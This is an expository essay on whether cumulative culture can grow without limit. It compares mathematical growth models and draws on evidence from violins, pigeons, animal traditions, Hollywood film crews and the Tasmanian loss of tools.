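# Whether cumulative culture grows without bound or draws on a bounded resource

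## What is cumulative culture, and what would a limit on it look like?

Cumulative culture is knowledge and technique that people learn from one another and improve over generations, until the result exceeds anything one person could have invented alone. The term dates from 1993, when the psychologist Michael Tomasello and his colleagues used it to explain why human traditions grow more complex over time while those of other animals seem not to. Derex (2026), in *Cumulative Culture*, counts norms, institutions, languages and sciences such as physics and medicine as products of this process, along with tools.

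Whether this build-up can continue forever is an open question. Knowledge might grow like money at compound interest, with each idea making further ideas possible. Or it might draw on a limited stock of discoveries, where the easy ones are made first and the stock may run out. A third possibility, easily confused with the second, is that each advance takes more effort than the last but no level of knowledge is out of reach. Telling these apart requires a clear idea of what accumulates and a little mathematics.

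### A worked example: the violin's sound holes

The openings in the front of a violin are an example of cumulative culture, and they are better measured than most historical examples. MIT's *Power Efficiency in the Violin* describes how their shape changed. Makers of the fithele, a tenth-century ancestor of the violin, cut round holes. Later makers cut semicircles, then a c-shape that grew longer, and finally the f-shape that violins still have.

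Nia, Jain and colleagues (2015), in *The evolution of air resonance power efficiency in the violin*, worked out how these changes affected the sound. Most of the air flows near the edge of a hole, so the flow depends on the length of the edge rather than the area. A long thin hole therefore radiates more power than a round one of the same area at the instrument's lowest resonance, which strengthens its low notes. The change from circle to f-hole roughly doubled the power efficiency when every other dimension was held at that of a 1703 Stradivari violin.

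The f-shaped hole then continued to improve. Across 470 violins made in the Amati, Stradivari and Guarneri workshops in Cremona from about 1550 to 1750, the f-holes lengthened by roughly 30%, and Nia and colleagues estimate the corresponding gain in power at roughly 60%. The makers did not need a theory of air flow, because the change was slow enough that small copying errors could have supplied all the variation, provided that makers went on to copy the more powerful instruments. But a rate consistent with copying error doesn't rule out that some makers lengthened the holes on purpose. Some radical nineteenth-century designs differed from earlier ones by more than copying error would explain, and these were less efficient.

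### The ratchet

Tomasello compares this process to a ratchet, a toothed wheel that turns only one way. Someone improves a practice, others adopt the improvement and may keep it unchanged for generations, and then someone improves it again. Mesoudi and Thornton (2018), in *What is cumulative cultural evolution?*, reduce the idea to four conditions: a behaviour or its product changes, other individuals learn the new version socially, the new version performs better, and the cycle repeats. The violin meets all four, but fashions in first names do not, because the new names don't work any better than the old ones.

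The anthropologists Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson instead distinguish human culture by its outcome, which is behaviour that "no single human individual could invent on their own". Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, in *The cultural evolution of technology*, support this with the fate of the Franklin expedition of 1846, whose members spent two winters trapped in the Arctic ice, the second at King William Island. The Central Inuit have lived around that island for at least 700 years, relying on snow houses, caribou-skin clothing and multi-part harpoons for hunting seals at their breathing holes. Franklin's men had the same brains as the Inuit and ample time to learn, but all of them died of starvation and scurvy. This was not a controlled experiment, though Boyd and colleagues say that stranded European explorers repeated it many times. A cleaner test is hard to imagine because, as Mesoudi and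 Thornton point out, every human subject has already learned a great deal from their culture.

Populations can also lose culture they have accumulated. Derex gives the standard example, the loss of complex tools in Tasmania, which some researchers attribute to changes in the island's population. Derex adds that researchers still don't agree on a definition of cumulative culture. Some now put less weight on improvement and more on open-endedness, the capacity to keep producing new and increasingly diverse things with no fixed end state.

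### Storage outside the head

A purely oral tradition can hold only what people alive at the same time can remember. Writing removes that limit. Weimer (2024) argues that the decisive step towards modern civilisation was the move from speech, which fades, to symbols that a reader can retrieve later. He holds that only scripts that map letters onto sounds achieved this adequately. The psychologist Merlin Donald made a related argument in his 1991 book *Origins of the Modern Mind*. As P2P Foundation's *Three Stages in the Evolution of Culture and Cognition* summarises his view, writing gave people an "external storage system", and knowing how to find information came to matter more than memorising it.

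Print made copies cheap, so one fire no longer destroyed the only copy of a text. Databases let people search collections that nobody has read in full. Each step let a society keep more information, so the memory of living people no longer sets the limit on cumulative culture. But none of these steps increased how much one person can learn in a lifetime, and stored text is of little use if nobody left can understand it.

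### Why using an idea does not use it up

In the early nineteenth century, Cornish mine owners used steam engines to pump water out of their shafts, and from about 1810 a monthly report published each engine's performance. The measure was "duty", the number of pounds of water an engine could raise by one foot per bushel of coal. Over the next thirty years, duty rose from around 20 million to around 90 million. The economic historian Nuvolari calls this arrangement collective invention and credits it with a sustained flow of improvements.

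Those pumps needed both coal and know-how. Coal burned at one mine was gone, but once one engineer had shown a better way to work the steam, every other engineer in the county could use it without leaving less for the rest. Economists call goods like this know-how non-rival, and Paul Romer built a theory of economic growth on that property in 1990.

Non-rivalry rules out the crudest version of the mining picture, because people don't use up the theorem of Pythagoras by applying it. But the supply of undiscovered ideas could still run out. Each discovery removes one idea from that supply, and non-rivalry doesn't determine whether the supply refills or whether it is finite at all.

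Discovery can also stop while there is plenty left to discover. Mesoudi and Thornton describe innovation as a dilemma of cooperation, in which inventors put effort into finding something out and others copy it with less. If people gain more by copying than by inventing, they may stop inventing, much as fishermen may ruin a fishery that none of them has a reason to protect. Patents and patronage are attempts to solve this problem. In a society that failed to solve it, knowledge would level off.

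### Four things that might be bounded

The claim that culture has a limit could refer to any of four limits, and one does not imply the others.

The simplest measure of cumulative culture is the number of distinct items, such as designs, words, recipes or theorems. A bound on this number would mean that we eventually run out of new ones. But endless growth in the number would not by itself establish endless progress, since parents could go on inventing first names indefinitely without improving anything.

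Limits can also apply to what the items enable people to do. The hard limit on a single task is often easy to find. A route home cannot be shorter than a straight line, and a steam engine cannot get more energy out of a bushel of coal than the coal contains. But even if every task has such a limit, the number of tasks could keep rising. Mesoudi and Thornton give the example of the car, which created a whole field of new problems in rubber tyres.

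A limit might instead apply to the speed of growth. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026) distinguishes this from a ceiling on the level in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a study of AI systems that help to build better ones. He works through two cases. If a quantity can gain only a fixed maximum amount per year, its curve straightens into a sloping line. If it can gain only a fixed maximum percentage per year, its curve settles into an exponential. In both cases the quantity eventually passes every level, so evidence that progress cannot keep accelerating is not evidence that it must end.

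Value to people is the hardest of the four to measure. Knowledge of quantum physics probably does not give anyone more children, as Mesoudi and Thornton remark, though it may bring a salary and some status. In the arts, it is unclear what would count as an improvement. *From Beethoven to Beyoncé* discusses music, where the answer depends on which measure of performance one accepts. Value could also level off while ability continues to rise, as when violins are already loud enough and making them louder helps nobody. It could even fall if people mostly learn to make weapons.

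### Three models of growth

In the models that follow, A is the stock of knowledge, measured however the modeller chooses, and dA/dt is the speed at which it grows.

The compounding model makes the speed proportional to the stock:

dA/dt = kA

Its solution is exponential growth, A(t) = A₀·e^(kt), where A₀ is the stock at the start and k is the growth rate. The stock takes the same time to double whatever its size, about 35 years at 2% a year.

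In the finite-stock model there are K things to know, and no more:

dA/dt = k(K − A)

The term in brackets is what remains undiscovered. The equation follows if each undiscovered item has the same chance of being found in any given year, so that finds become rarer only because fewer items are left. (A real mine would also slow down because the richest seams are mined first.) Growth is fastest at the beginning and slows as the stock approaches K. The remainder, rather than the stock, changes by a constant proportion each year. With k at 2% a year, half of what is left is found about every 35 years.

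A variant that combines the two forces is the logistic equation, which Ord writes as dA/dt = kA − kA²/K. Its curve is S-shaped. While A is small, the second term has little effect and growth looks exponential. The plateau at K becomes visible only later, so a long record of exponential growth is compatible with a ceiling.

The diminishing-returns model comes from the economist Charles Jones, who introduced this type of growth theory in 1995. In Ord's notation it reads:

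dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1−β)

L is research effort, which one can think of as the number of researchers, and δ is a constant for how productive each of them is. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, allows for duplicated work. If λ is one half, doubling the output takes four times as many researchers. The fishing-out parameter, β, measures how steeply the effort needed for a further proportional advance rises as the stock grows. If β is zero and L is constant, the equation reduces to the compounding model. Economists have tried to estimate β from data on research.

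Suppose that effort stays constant and β is 3. Then 1 − β is −2, so the speed of growth is a constant divided by A². Each time A doubles, the speed falls to a quarter. The next doubling also covers twice the distance (from 2 to 4 instead of from 1 to 2, for example), so it takes 8 times as long. For other values of β, the factor is 2^β. If the first doubling takes 10 years, the second takes 80, the third 640 and the fourth 5,120.

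Even so, A grows without bound. If A starts at 1 and t is in years, the solution for this case is A(t) = (1 + 0.7t)^(1/3), which eventually passes any given level. The table compares the three models, with K set to 4. Each starts at 1 and doubles in the first ten years.

| Year | Compounding | Finite stock (K = 4) | Diminishing returns (β = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
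| 20 | 4 | 2.67 | 2.47 |
| 50 | 32 | 3.60 | 3.30 |
| 90 | 512 | 3.92 | 4.00 |
| 730 | about 9 × 10²¹ | 4.00 | 8.00 |

The process with a ceiling is ahead of the slow process without one from year 10 until about year 83. Anyone judging by the first 50 years would therefore mistake the process with a ceiling for the one that grows without limit.

Discoveries can keep getting harder to make even if there is no limit to how many can be made. Plotting the speed of growth against the stock shows whether there is a limit. If the line falls, discovery is slowing down, and if it reaches zero at a finite stock, that stock is the ceiling. The line reaches zero at K in the finite-stock model, but in the diminishing-returns model it only approaches zero, however large β is.

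This is only limited comfort, for two reasons. First, unlimited growth can be uselessly slow. In the example above, a thousandfold increase takes about 1.4 billion years. Second, economists who use Jones's equation have assumed that there is no ceiling rather than discovered it. Ord notes that diminishing returns can never halt growth in these models only because economists chose a simple power law, and that slightly more flexible equations easily produce plateaus.

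The question is also hard to settle with data. Suppose one process has speed 1/A² and another has speed 2 × (1.5 − A), and both start at A = 1. Their speeds are equal at first and differ by only about 3% after A has grown by 10%. By the time A has grown by 50%, the second process has reached its ceiling and stopped, while the first is still running at 44% of its original speed. Measurements of knowledge tend to be rough, so the two processes would be indistinguishable for much of the way.

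The diminishing-returns model can also produce steady exponential growth, so a record of such growth doesn't favor the compounding model. If the number of researchers rises at a constant rate n, knowledge in the diminishing-returns model eventually grows exponentially at the rate λn/β. With λ at 1 and β at 3, a research workforce that grows by 3% a year yields knowledge that grows by 1% a year. Ord reports that Jones himself suggested a growing population had driven the exponential rise of technology in this way. Separating the two models therefore requires data on research effort as well as on knowledge.

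### How the choice of measure changes the answer

The shape of all these curves depends on how one measures knowledge. If A grows exponentially, its logarithm grows linearly. Ord gives the example of computer chess. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the Elo scale, the usual rating system for players. But Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, based on the odds of winning, so it is also correct to say that they have improved exponentially on that measure.

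The fishing-out parameter, β, is just as sensitive to how knowledge is measured. The cubes of the numbers in the table's last column are 1, 8, 15, 36, 64 and 512, which form a straight line when plotted against the year. A researcher who measured knowledge as A³ would therefore report steady progress over the same history, with a β of 1 instead of 3.

A quantity that grows without end still does so after we take its logarithm or cube, but other changes of measure can make its growth bounded. Ord compares two measures of a machine that sometimes makes mistakes, the average time between failures and the percentage of tasks it gets right. Suppose that engineers halve a machine's failure rate every year, starting from one failure in 10 tasks. The number of tasks per failure goes 10, 20, 40, 80, and can go on doubling for ever. The percentage of correct results goes 90, 95, 97.5, 98.75, and can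 never pass 100.

The first series follows the compounding model and the second follows the finite-stock model, though both describe the same machine. The correspondence is exact, because if A follows the finite-stock equation, then 1/(K − A) follows the compounding one with the same k. The mathematics doesn't determine which of the two is the right measure. Going from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one point to a student's mark, but for passengers on an aircraft it means a tenth as many failures.

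## Does human culture stay open-ended where animal cultures stop?

Many animals learn from one another, and some of their traditions improve over generations and then level off. In the simplest cases, biologists know where the improvement stops and why.

Sasaki and Biro found such a case in homing pigeons. They flew the birds in pairs and repeatedly replaced the more experienced bird with a naive one. Over these artificial generations, the pairs found increasingly direct routes and outperformed pairs that stayed together. Derex (2022) points out in *Human cumulative culture and the exploitation of natural phenomena* that this meets all four of Mesoudi and Thornton's conditions for cumulative culture. But the route can't improve any further once the pigeons fly in a straight line.

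### Accumulation in other species

Many researchers thought that accumulation itself set human culture apart. In the early 2000s, Tomasello's team gave cognitive tests to 105 children, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. According to The Conversation's *How are Humans Different From Other Animals?*, the children outperformed the apes only at social learning. That result fits the idea that humans are unusual because they copy well enough for improvements to build up.

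Morgan and Feldman (2024), in *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative*, reject this explanation. They compare human culture with animal cultures and with two other forms of inheritance, epigenetic inheritance (offspring receive chemical marks that affect which genes are active) and parental effects (a parent's condition or behaviour shapes its young). They conclude that cumulative change and faithful transmission both occur outside human culture, so neither is likely to explain what human culture can do.

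Arizona State University's *What makes human culture unique?* (2024) describes some of the animal cases. A new leafcutter ant queen takes a mouthful of her mother's fungus to start her own colony, and over millions of years the fungus in these colonies has become genetically different from wild fungus. Humpback whale songs spread between groups and grow more complex. Chimpanzees have used tools for thousands of years, perhaps millions.

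These cases aren't equally strong. The whales learn their songs from each other, but the ants pass on a crop, which is culture only in a loose sense. The age of chimpanzee tool use is evidence that a tradition can last, but not that it improves. Birds provide better evidence of stable transmission. *The reach of gene–culture coevolution in animals* gives the example of great tits, which disproportionately adopt the most common way of foraging and so keep local traditions stable.

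Morgan and Feldman then weigh seven other explanations. Three are that people can pass on what they acquire during their lives, learn from many people besides their parents, and produce new variants on purpose rather than at random. Three more concern culture's effects on individual survival, the spread of genes and the course of evolution. Some of these features are not unique to humans, since minnows also learn from unrelated fish to recognise predators. Morgan and Feldman settle on the seventh, the scope of variation, which is the range of things that a system of inheritance can carry. They argue that this range is open-ended in human culture.

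They propose that the cognitive basis of this open-endedness is the ability to handle goals within goals. Morgan's example is making breakfast for his sons. He has to fetch the pots, add the ingredients in the right order, cook them while checking the temperature, and serve the result. Each of these subgoals has its own steps. An animal that cannot plan this way has fewer behaviours available to it, however faithfully it copies them.

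The cognitive argument is not enough to support Morgan's claim that human culture "never has to stop". Suppose there are 10 possible actions at each step. An animal that can manage 3 steps has 1,000 sequences available, and one that can manage 20 has 10²⁰. No society could try them all, but the number is finite, and most of the sequences would be useless.

### What an ape could reinvent

In 2009, Claudio Tennie and his colleagues proposed a stricter account of animal culture, the "zone of latent solutions". A latent solution is a behaviour that any able-bodied ape could work out for itself in the right circumstances. Watching another ape crack nuts may draw a young chimpanzee's attention to nuts and stones, but on this account the chimpanzee then works out the technique for itself. A tradition can therefore last for many generations without anyone copying the technique. The account also implies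 that apes cannot build on an improvement outside the zone, because the next generation could neither work it out alone nor copy it.

Borg, Buskell and colleagues (2022), a group that includes Tennie, use this theory in *Evolved Open-Endedness in Cultural Evolution* to distinguish bounded from unbounded cultural evolution. Evolution is bounded when a population has little or no ability to produce modifications, retain them or pass them on, so it explores only a small set of traits. It is unbounded when the population has these abilities and the environment also allows exploration, for example because it is rich in natural resources. The group thinks only human culture is both cumulative and unbounded. In their view, a key ability is copying know-how, which means reproducing the parts of a behaviour and how they fit together.

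Under this definition, a culture could become bounded again even if people lost none of their abilities. They would run out of improvements if there were nothing new left in the environment to exploit.

Borg and colleagues also separate "wide" cultural evolution from "tall". Chimpanzees fish for termites with blades of grass and scoop algae out of water with branches. Neither technique depends on the other, so a culture that gains both has grown wider. Tall evolution builds on earlier steps. People who hit fish with rocks might throw the rocks, then tie a cord to each rock to retrieve it, then use several cords together and eventually connect them into a net. Borg and colleagues think open-endedness requires both kinds of growth, but they don't treat either as proof of it.

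Tennie's theory treats most apparent accumulation in apes as reinvention, which conflicts with Morgan and Feldman's claim that other species accumulate culture. Borg and colleagues acknowledge some contrary evidence, mostly from highly structured learning environments. Both sides think that animal cultures stop accumulating, so their dispute has limited bearing on the question of ceilings.

Andersson and Czárán (2023), in *The transition from animal to human culture*, point out that an animal that copies badly usually does better to find its own solution, so it is unclear why natural selection would have favoured the first, poor forms of copying. Unambiguous evidence that our ancestors copied know-how faithfully dates from only about half a million years ago, more than a million years after their behaviour began to diverge from that of other apes. Andersson and Czárán suggest that human culture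 instead got started through early groups passing on whole combinations of simple traditions when they split in two. Groups with better combinations grew and split more often, so those combinations spread. Their simulation shows that this mechanism could work, but not that our ancestors used it.

### Why a better spear-thrower never becomes a bow

Derex suggests how a culture gets past a ceiling. All technologies rely on natural phenomena, which Derex defines as features of the environment that produce reliable effects. For example, a sharp edge cuts softer material, and a rolling object meets less friction than a sliding one. Derex divides cumulative culture into two processes. Type I refines a trait that uses a given set of phenomena, while Type II brings a new phenomenon into use.

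Spear-throwers and bows both use leverage to launch a projectile faster than a hunter could throw it by hand. A community could refine its spear-throwers for generations by trying different lengths and shapes, but the gains would shrink as the design approached the best that leverage allows. The bow also uses elasticity. The archer stores energy by bending the wood slowly, and the wood releases it quickly. Refining a rigid spear-thrower would never lead to this, but once people have a bow, they can refine it toward a higher limit.

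Derex cites an observation by Muthukrishna and Henrich that people in Australia never developed bows, spring traps or string instruments, all of which depend on stored elastic energy. It is hard to know what anyone there noticed about bent branches, but the absence of all three fits the idea that not knowing about one phenomenon prevents a whole family of inventions. Elasticity may be easy to miss because it is useless to a hunter until it is combined with other things.

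The same pattern can repeat within a single tool. Chimpanzees make crude spears by biting the tips of branches. Better biting would sharpen the tips only so far, because biting also crushes and dampens the fibres. A stone flake removes that limit by cutting the fibres cleanly. The next problem is that a very sharp tip breaks easily, which hardening the wood with fire helps prevent.

Derex's account is verbal, but a small change to the finite-stock model expresses it. Let A be the performance of a technology and K the best performance that the phenomena in use allow. Type I closes the gap between them at the rate k, and Type II raises K. If new phenomena raise K by a steady proportion g each year, A eventually grows at the same rate and settles at a fixed fraction of K:

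A/K = k/(k + g)

With k at 10% a year and g at 2%, performance stays at about 83% of the current limit and grows by 2% a year. Faster refinement would bring A closer to K, but it wouldn't change the long-run growth rate, which depends only on how quickly people bring new phenomena into use. In this model, a culture can stay close to its current limit and still grow without bound, as long as the limit keeps rising.

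Derex's distinction also clarifies what one individual could achieve alone. In one experiment, people took turns improving a wheel by moving four weights along its spokes. A newcomer choosing at random had a 1 in 20,736 chance of picking the best arrangement. Derex argues that the chance of inventing a bow this way is effectively zero, because someone who has never seen one has no reason to perform the laborious steps involved.

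This is close to Morgan and Feldman's idea about subgoals. Animals can learn long sequences if each added step brings a reward. For example, a chimpanzee that already cracks nuts may discover by accident that putting a hard surface under the nut works better. But animals rarely seem willing to work on a step that has no value until later steps are complete.

But Derex's account doesn't establish that the limit can always be raised, since the supply of useful phenomena might itself be finite.

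### Has technology become more complex?

People often support the claim that human culture is open-ended by comparing a hand axe with a smartphone. In *Complexity and technological evolution*, Vaesen and Houkes (2017) argue that researchers have assumed from examples like this that technology generally becomes more complex, without testing that assumption.

Vaesen and Houkes distinguish five versions of the claim. The weakest is that human culture has produced complex technologies. The second adds that some of these are too complex for one person to have invented. The other three are that complexity rises overall, that it rises in every generation, and that it rises along a definite curve, such as an exponential. They test the claim that complexity rises overall. A good test would measure complexity along many lines of descent, chosen to represent human technology as a whole, but they found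 no dataset that did this.

One difficulty is that different measures of complexity give conflicting results. Vaesen and Houkes list nine measures. An automatic gearbox, for example, has more parts than a manual one but is simpler to use. Another difficulty is that a standard sequence of human tools, from flaked stones to the computer, leaves out the simple tools that remained in use throughout. People made one-piece wooden spears in the Pleistocene and were still making them in New Guinea and Australia in recent times.

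The evidence that Vaesen and Houkes did find is mixed:

| Technology | Measure | Trend |
|---|---|---|
| Selected types of Palaeolithic stone tool | Steps in manufacture | Up |
| 11,667 stone artefacts from a cave on Flores, spanning about 95,000 years | Median number of blows per artefact | Flat |
| Software | Lines of code and number of modules | Up |
| Software | Links between modules, as a share of possible links | No increase |
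| European recipes, medieval to modern | Steps, techniques and ingredients | Up |
| Patents, 1835–2005 | Classification codes per patent | Up |

Vaesen and Houkes conclude that this evidence is too limited to settle the question. Most of the upward trends come from modern industrial societies or from tools that researchers chose because they were typical of their period.

Their argument is a good reason not to treat rising complexity as established, but a weaker reason to believe in a ceiling. Technology can improve by becoming simpler. The British company W&T Avery introduced a shop scale in 1983 and replaced it three years later with one that did the same job with far fewer parts. Extra parts can also make a tool worse. Inuit hunters attached floats to their harpoons to tire diving seals, but adding another float would make the harpoon harder to aim. Vaesen and Houkes suggest that diversity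 or efficiency might be better measures of accumulation.

### Patents and film crews

The philosopher Mark Bedau and his colleagues developed "evolutionary activity statistics" to measure open-endedness more directly in computer simulations of evolution. Each component, such as a gene, has a counter that rises while the component stays in use. If components with high counts keep appearing, the system is producing novelties that last. To exclude components that survive by luck, researchers compare the results with a "shadow" version of the simulation that has no selection.

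Bedau's group applied the method to patents by counting how often later patents cited each one. Borg and colleagues cite this work as evidence that technology keeps producing new lines of invention while extending existing ones. But the number of earlier patents cited by the average patent about tripled over the period, so part of any rise in activity could reflect changes in citation practice. There is also no shadow version of the patent system to compare it with.

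Tinits and Sobchuk (2020), in *Open-ended cumulative cultural evolution of Hollywood film crews*, looked for open-endedness in an art form. They took the 100 best-rated of the most popular American films from each decade between 1910 and 2010 and collected 147,808 entries for non-acting jobs on them. The average crew grew from 8 people in the 1910s to 604 in the 2000s, and the number of different jobs per film from about 7 to 283. During the two periods of rapid growth, crews grew by 5.9% a year and the number of different jobs by 5.0%.

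Jobs also accumulated. Of the jobs present in at least 10% of a decade's films, 91% stayed about as common or became more common in the next decade, compared with 43% of rarer jobs. The number of jobs that appeared in at least half of a decade's films rose from five in the 1910s to 110 in the 2000s. To check whether larger crews would share more jobs by chance, Tinits and Sobchuk built 1,000 random datasets from the same jobs, and the number of widely shared jobs stayed roughly flat in them.

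They also compared the number of new job titles in each decade with the number carried over from earlier decades. After allowing for the overall growth in jobs, twice as many old titles went with about 1.8 times as many new ones. The compounding model predicts twice as many, which is within the estimate's range of uncertainty. Within groups of related jobs, the figure was about 1.7, with a range that excludes 2. This looks like a mild case of diminishing returns. The true effect may be stronger, because the calculation doesn't account for the rising number of people making each film.

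It is unclear how much we can learn about films from this growth. Crew size measures how many people work on a film, and a film that needs 604 people is not obviously better than one that needed 8. Rising crew sizes could mean that film-makers can do more, or that each improvement now takes more work. Some of the increase may also come from fuller records for recent films, although Tinits and Sobchuk gave less weight to films with incomplete data.

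### How much an unbroken record rules out

Growth of this kind cannot continue for long, even though the Hollywood data show no slowdown at the end. At 5.9% a year, a crew of 604 would include everyone now alive in less than 300 years.

A record of growth rules out low ceilings. In the logistic model, a stock A with ceiling K grows at the proportional rate k(1 − A/K), so the rate has fallen by only a tenth when the stock reaches a tenth of its ceiling. If researchers can detect a fall of a tenth but nothing smaller, a steady rate implies that the ceiling is at least ten times the present level. They still cannot distinguish a ceiling a hundred times the present level from no ceiling at all.

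Even that inference assumes that the limit is fixed. In one version of Derex's account, the limit rises by 2% a year. If people then stopped finding new phenomena, the limit would stop rising, but performance would still grow by 2% a year at first because it was below the limit. The gap between them would halve about every seven years, and performance could rise by only another 20% in total. The earlier record would look the same whether or not the limit was about to stop rising.

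A pause in growth is just as hard to interpret. Hollywood crews stopped growing in the mid-twentieth century, when television was taking the cinema's audience and antitrust cases were breaking up the largest studios. Growth resumed in the 1960s, but an observer in 1955 might have concluded that film crews had reached their natural size. The crews of Broadway musicals also seem to have peaked around the middle of the century, and Tinits and Sobchuk suggest that a stage production has less room to expand. For the pigeons, geometry shows that the plateau is permanent, so a longer series of flights would add little evidence.

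We have only one record of human culture as a whole, and that culture has not stopped growing so far. Winters and Charbonneau (2026), in *Modelling the emergence of open-ended cultural evolution*, found that open-ended growth was extremely rare in their simulations, most of which ran out of resources. If real societies resemble these simulations, a long history of growth could be the result of luck.

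## Can a society know more than its members can learn and pass on?

Each generation has to learn what earlier ones found before it can add anything, but people have limited time for learning and make mistakes when they copy. Either problem can limit how much a society knows, even if there is always more to discover.

### A lifetime spent catching up

Mesoudi (2011), in *Variable Cultural Acquisition Costs Constrain Cumulative Cultural Evolution*, built a simulation around the limited time people have to learn. The motivating example is mathematics, which British students learn in roughly the order that people discovered it. At age 5 to 7 they learn basic arithmetic, which Babylonian scholars had by about 2000 BC. They learn algebra at 11 to 14 and calculus, which dates from the 1680s, at 16 to 18. They reach measure theory, which dates from around 1900, at 22 at the earliest. Master's students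 learn almost nothing newer, so anyone who wants to add to the subject still has another century of mathematics to learn.

In the simulation, each person has 1,000 units of effort to use over a lifetime. Copying a trait, such as a technique or an idea, takes 5 units, and trying to invent one takes 10. The traits form a single sequence, so nobody can learn the third without the second. Newcomers copy what they can from the previous generation and use any remaining effort to try to invent the next traits in the sequence. About half of these attempts fail.

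The first generation has nobody to copy, so a person of average luck makes 100 attempts and ends up with about 50 traits. Someone in the second generation uses 250 units to copy those 50, has enough left for 75 attempts, and ends up with about 88. The third generation reaches about 116. Each generation closes a quarter of the remaining distance to 200 traits, where copying would use up the whole budget. Progress can be faster than this, because learners can copy whoever got furthest.

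If B is the budget, c the cost of copying a trait and i the cost of an attempt to invent one, the longest sequence that a society can build is:

s_max = (B − i)/c + 1

With Mesoudi's numbers this gives 199, because a person who has copied 199 traits has only 5 units left, too few for another attempt. Doubling the budget raises the ceiling to 399, and halving the units needed to copy a trait raises it to 397. Halving the units needed to invent one raises it only to 200, though the society reaches its ceiling sooner.

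A larger population can't lengthen the sequence either, but it can improve the traits in it. Each step has 100 possible versions, and with more people, someone is more likely to find the best one. If learners pick the best version of each trait, this benefit stops growing at about 100 people. If they instead copy everything from the most accomplished person, their traits are worse, because they copy that person's bad ideas along with the good ones. Mesoudi suggests Newton's alchemy as an idea that might have spread this way.

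Mesoudi also ran versions in which learning and invention took less effort as culture grew, as they might after the invention of printing or a new laboratory technique. Growth was slow at first, then rapid, and then it stopped. Copying a trait initially took 100 units of effort in these runs, so a person could learn at most 10. There was still a ceiling, at about 1,000 traits, only because the effort could not fall below 1 unit per trait.

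The ceiling therefore depends on assuming that everyone has a fixed amount of time and effort for learning, that every trait takes some of it to learn, and that everyone has to learn the whole sequence. The first assumption need not hold for a learner without a human lifespan, such as an AI system. Mesoudi acknowledges that the last is unrealistic, since real cultures develop along many lines at once.

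### Copying errors and the number of learners

Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, modeled a population in which everyone tries to copy the most skilled person. Most learners make mistakes and end up less skilled than that person, but if enough people try, the best of them may do better through luck or experiment. The next generation then copies that learner.

Let N be the number of learners, a the amount by which a typical learner falls short, and b the spread of the learners' results. Henrich assumes the results follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long upper tail. Its average lies 0.577b above its peak, and the best of N results is expected to be b·ln N above the average, where ln is the natural logarithm.

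The formula follows in two steps. The most skilled person starts b·ln N above the population's average. Those who copy that person end up, on average, a − 0.577b below them. Subtracting the loss from the lead gives the change in average skill per generation:

change = −a + b(0.577 + ln N)

Copying errors lower skill if learners all tend to fall short in the same way, but raise it if their results vary widely, because someone is then more likely to improve on the original.

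Setting the change to zero gives the critical population size, N* = e^(a/b − 0.577). A craft with a/b = 7 needs about 616 learners to survive, and one with a/b = 9 needs about 4,550. Each increase of 1 in a/b multiplies the required number by about 2.7.

Above the critical size, skill rises by the same amount in every generation and never stops. Henrich's equation therefore has a threshold but no ceiling. A ceiling appears once more advanced skills become harder to copy. Mesoudi makes this change by letting the loss grow in proportion to the current level of skill, z:

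change = −az + b(0.577 + ln N)

Skill now levels off at z_max = b(0.577 + ln N)/a. The equation has the same form as the finite-stock model, with a in place of k and z_max in place of K, but it contains no stock of discoveries. So a curve that levels off is not evidence that a society has run out of things to discover.

This ceiling rises slowly with population. With Mesoudi's values of 0.2 for a and 0.05 for b, 100 learners can sustain a skill level of about 1.30, and 200 learners about 1.47. Doubling the level that 100 learners can sustain would take about 17,800 learners.

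### The Tasmanian case

Henrich built the original model to explain the loss of tools in Tasmania. Rising seas cut the island off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, about 4,000 people lived there, and their toolkit had about 24 items. Aboriginal Australians across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including nets, boomerangs and multi-pronged fishing spears.

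At least part of this difference reflects loss, because earlier Tasmanians had made bone tools. At one site, the ratio of stone tools to bone tools rose from 3 to 1 about 7,000 years ago to 15 to 1 about 4,000 years ago. Bone tools disappeared from the record about 3,500 years ago. The stone tools gradually improved over the same period.

Henrich leaves out children and older adults, assumes that men and women practised different crafts, and estimates about 800 to 1,000 learners per craft. With that many learners, a craft with a/b = 7 would keep improving, while one with a/b = 9 would decay until only a simpler version remained. This fits the pattern of better stone tools and vanishing bone tools without assuming that Tasmanians were less intelligent than other people. But Henrich had no measurements of a or b for any Tasmanian craft, so the formula shows only that isolation could have caused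 the losses.

Some archaeologists think Tasmanians gave these things up for good reasons. Grease might have protected them from the cold better than clothing, for example, and seals and seabirds might have made fishing a waste of effort. Henrich replies by comparing the Tasmanians with the peoples of Tierra del Fuego, who lived in a colder place with similar winds and food. They used grease too, but they also had sewn capes, fishing nets, bows, harpoons and bark canoes. Their population was at least twice as large, and they remained in contact with groups to the north.

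Small populations can also lose tools by chance, if the few people who know a craft die or fail to pass it on. Henrich doubts that chance was the main cause, because chance would not affect complex tools more than simple ones, and people had thousands of years to reinvent what they had lost.

Part of the archaeological evidence is disputed. Fish bones vanish from Tasmanian sites about 3,800 years ago, which many archaeologists read as the end of fishing. Bassett suggested that the bones came from the stomachs of butchered seals, so the islanders may never have fished. Henrich points out that seal bones continue after fish bones stop. Even if Bassett is right, it is puzzling that people on a cool island never took up fishing.

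Other objections concern the model. According to *Population thinking and natural selection in dual-inheritance theory*, the anthropologist Dwight Read pointed to small populations that maintain highly complex technologies. In 2016 Vaesen and three colleagues disputed the assumption that learners can find and copy the most skilled person. If children copy only their parents, or people copy at random, the model no longer links population size to skill.

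Henrich and eight co-authors replied in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* that the 2004 paper had already covered a mixture of the two ways of learning. If learners copy the best person a fraction p of the time and their parents otherwise, the change in skill is p times as large, but the critical size stays the same. This holds only if children lose no skill, on average, when they copy their parents, which is an odd assumption in a model about copying losses. If they do lose skill, the critical size rises.

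The shape of the distribution also matters. *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography*, an earlier paper by Vaesen, tested a normal distribution instead of the Gumbel. The best person's lead over the average then grows roughly with the square root of ln N, so extra learners help less. Henrich and colleagues say this changes the size of the effect but not its direction.

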